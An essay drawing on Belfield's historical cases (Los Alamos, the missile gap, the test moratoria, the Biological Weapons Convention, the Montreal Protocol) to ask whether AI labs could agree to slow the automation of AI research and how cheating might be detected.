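Leo Szilárd, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, kept the idea secret for years because he feared what it could do. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic bomb research, because German scientists had been the first to split the atom and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get a bomb. But in June 1942 the Nazi leadership decided against a full-scale programme. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

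By late 1944 it had become clear at Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing their atomic bomb, that Germany was not going to build one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, felt he no longer had any reason to be there and left. He was the only scientist to resign on those grounds, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

Belfield guesses that the scientists' efforts may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. That is speculative, since nobody knows what governments would have spent on the bomb after the war. One reader of the essay objects that the physicists were right to be afraid, given what they could know and how terrible a Nazi bomb would have been. Belfield largely agrees about the decision to start, but puts more weight on the fact that the work continued after the news from Germany. The United States was still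 at war with Japan, which was another reason to continue, but it was not why Szilárd and Rotblat had joined the project.

The other case is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. In 1958 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1961, but that year it had four. The army and navy disputed the estimates, but the air force's view prevailed. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect. When a new estimate in 1961 corrected the error, the government classified it above top secret, so many of the people working to close the gap could not learn of it.

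Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. The United States expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and they took four. Belfield told another reader that he had not tried to find out whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. He offers the stories as a warning to check such estimates.

AI labs don't face quite the same risk, because their rivals clearly exist and release powerful models every few weeks. But a lab can't see how far a rival has automated its research, or whether the rival would slow down if it could. The lab could be badly wrong about either, and its competitors' secrecy would keep it from finding out. Labs that say they would slow down if others did may believe it, but Los Alamos suggests that people who have spent years on a project tend to find new reasons to finish it.

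### How research automation compares

| Case | Parties | Private gain from carrying on | Visibility of cheating | Penalty for cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Biologists in many countries | Scientific credit, with no products yet | Visible on publication | Colleagues' disapproval | Kept, then replaced by guidelines |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | 3 governments | Better weapons | High, except for small underground tests | None, except that rivals would resume too | Collapsed |
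| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 governments at first, 124 by 2003 | Small, since underground tests stayed legal | High | Rivals could withdraw | Held among its original parties |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Dozens of governments at first | A weapon that rivals had given up | Very low | None in practice | The Soviet Union cheated for about 18 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A small group of large producers and, in the end, every country | Small, since CFCs earned little | Fairly high, from trade records and measurements of the air | Loss of trade with members | Phase-out, with some smuggling |
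| Heritable genome editing after 2018 | Scientists and clinics worldwide | Fame and a few customers | Low unless someone talks | Prison in China | No further birth announced by 2023 |

In the cases where restraint held, the parties gave up little. Being able to observe rivals seems to matter less than one might expect, since the testing moratorium collapsed although everyone could see most tests, while the biologists kept their pause with no monitoring. But the cases differ in several ways at once, and six are far too few to separate the causes.

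Of the conditions that help rivals hold back, a small number of parties is the one that research automation meets best. A handful of American labs and a few Chinese ones are at or near the frontier, which is closer to the small number of CFC producers than to the thousands of laboratories that could edit an embryo.

Private gain is a bigger obstacle to restraint in automated AI research than in any case in the table. DuPont was giving up a product that earned it little, whereas the leading labs' revenue is large and growing fast. The labs would keep some of that revenue under a limit on automated research, because they could still sell their current models. But the limit would delay their next models, and customers soon move on to newer ones.

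Cheating on limits on automated AI research would be about as hard to detect as cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was. Nuclear tests can be detected because they shake the ground, and CFCs because they stay in the air for decades, but an AI agent that designs experiments leaves only records on its owner's computers. Data centres are easy to find, but so were many of the Soviet biological weapons institutes, which looked like vaccine plants from outside. Inspectors inside a lab would still have to judge what each computing job was for, which is harder than telling a nuclear test from an earthquake.

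AI labs also face no penalty yet for automating their research. The White House Accord is voluntary and does not limit automation. Governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's penalties for non-members by refusing chips or contracts to any lab that stayed outside an agreement. This would work best if all the countries that make the chips took part.

AI labs are in one respect easier to control than the Soviet Union was, because they are companies. A government can demand their records, fine them or prosecute their managers, as China prosecuted He Jiankui. These powers don't help when the government itself wants the research to go faster, or when the lab is in another country.

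The Soviet programme kept its secret for years because its scientists could not easily leave or speak to a newspaper. Employees of AI labs, by contrast, change jobs often, know people at rival companies and have already told reporters about rushed safety tests. They may be the best available check on a promise to automate more slowly. But a lab that broke that promise would need fewer people to do its research, so fewer would be in a position to notice.
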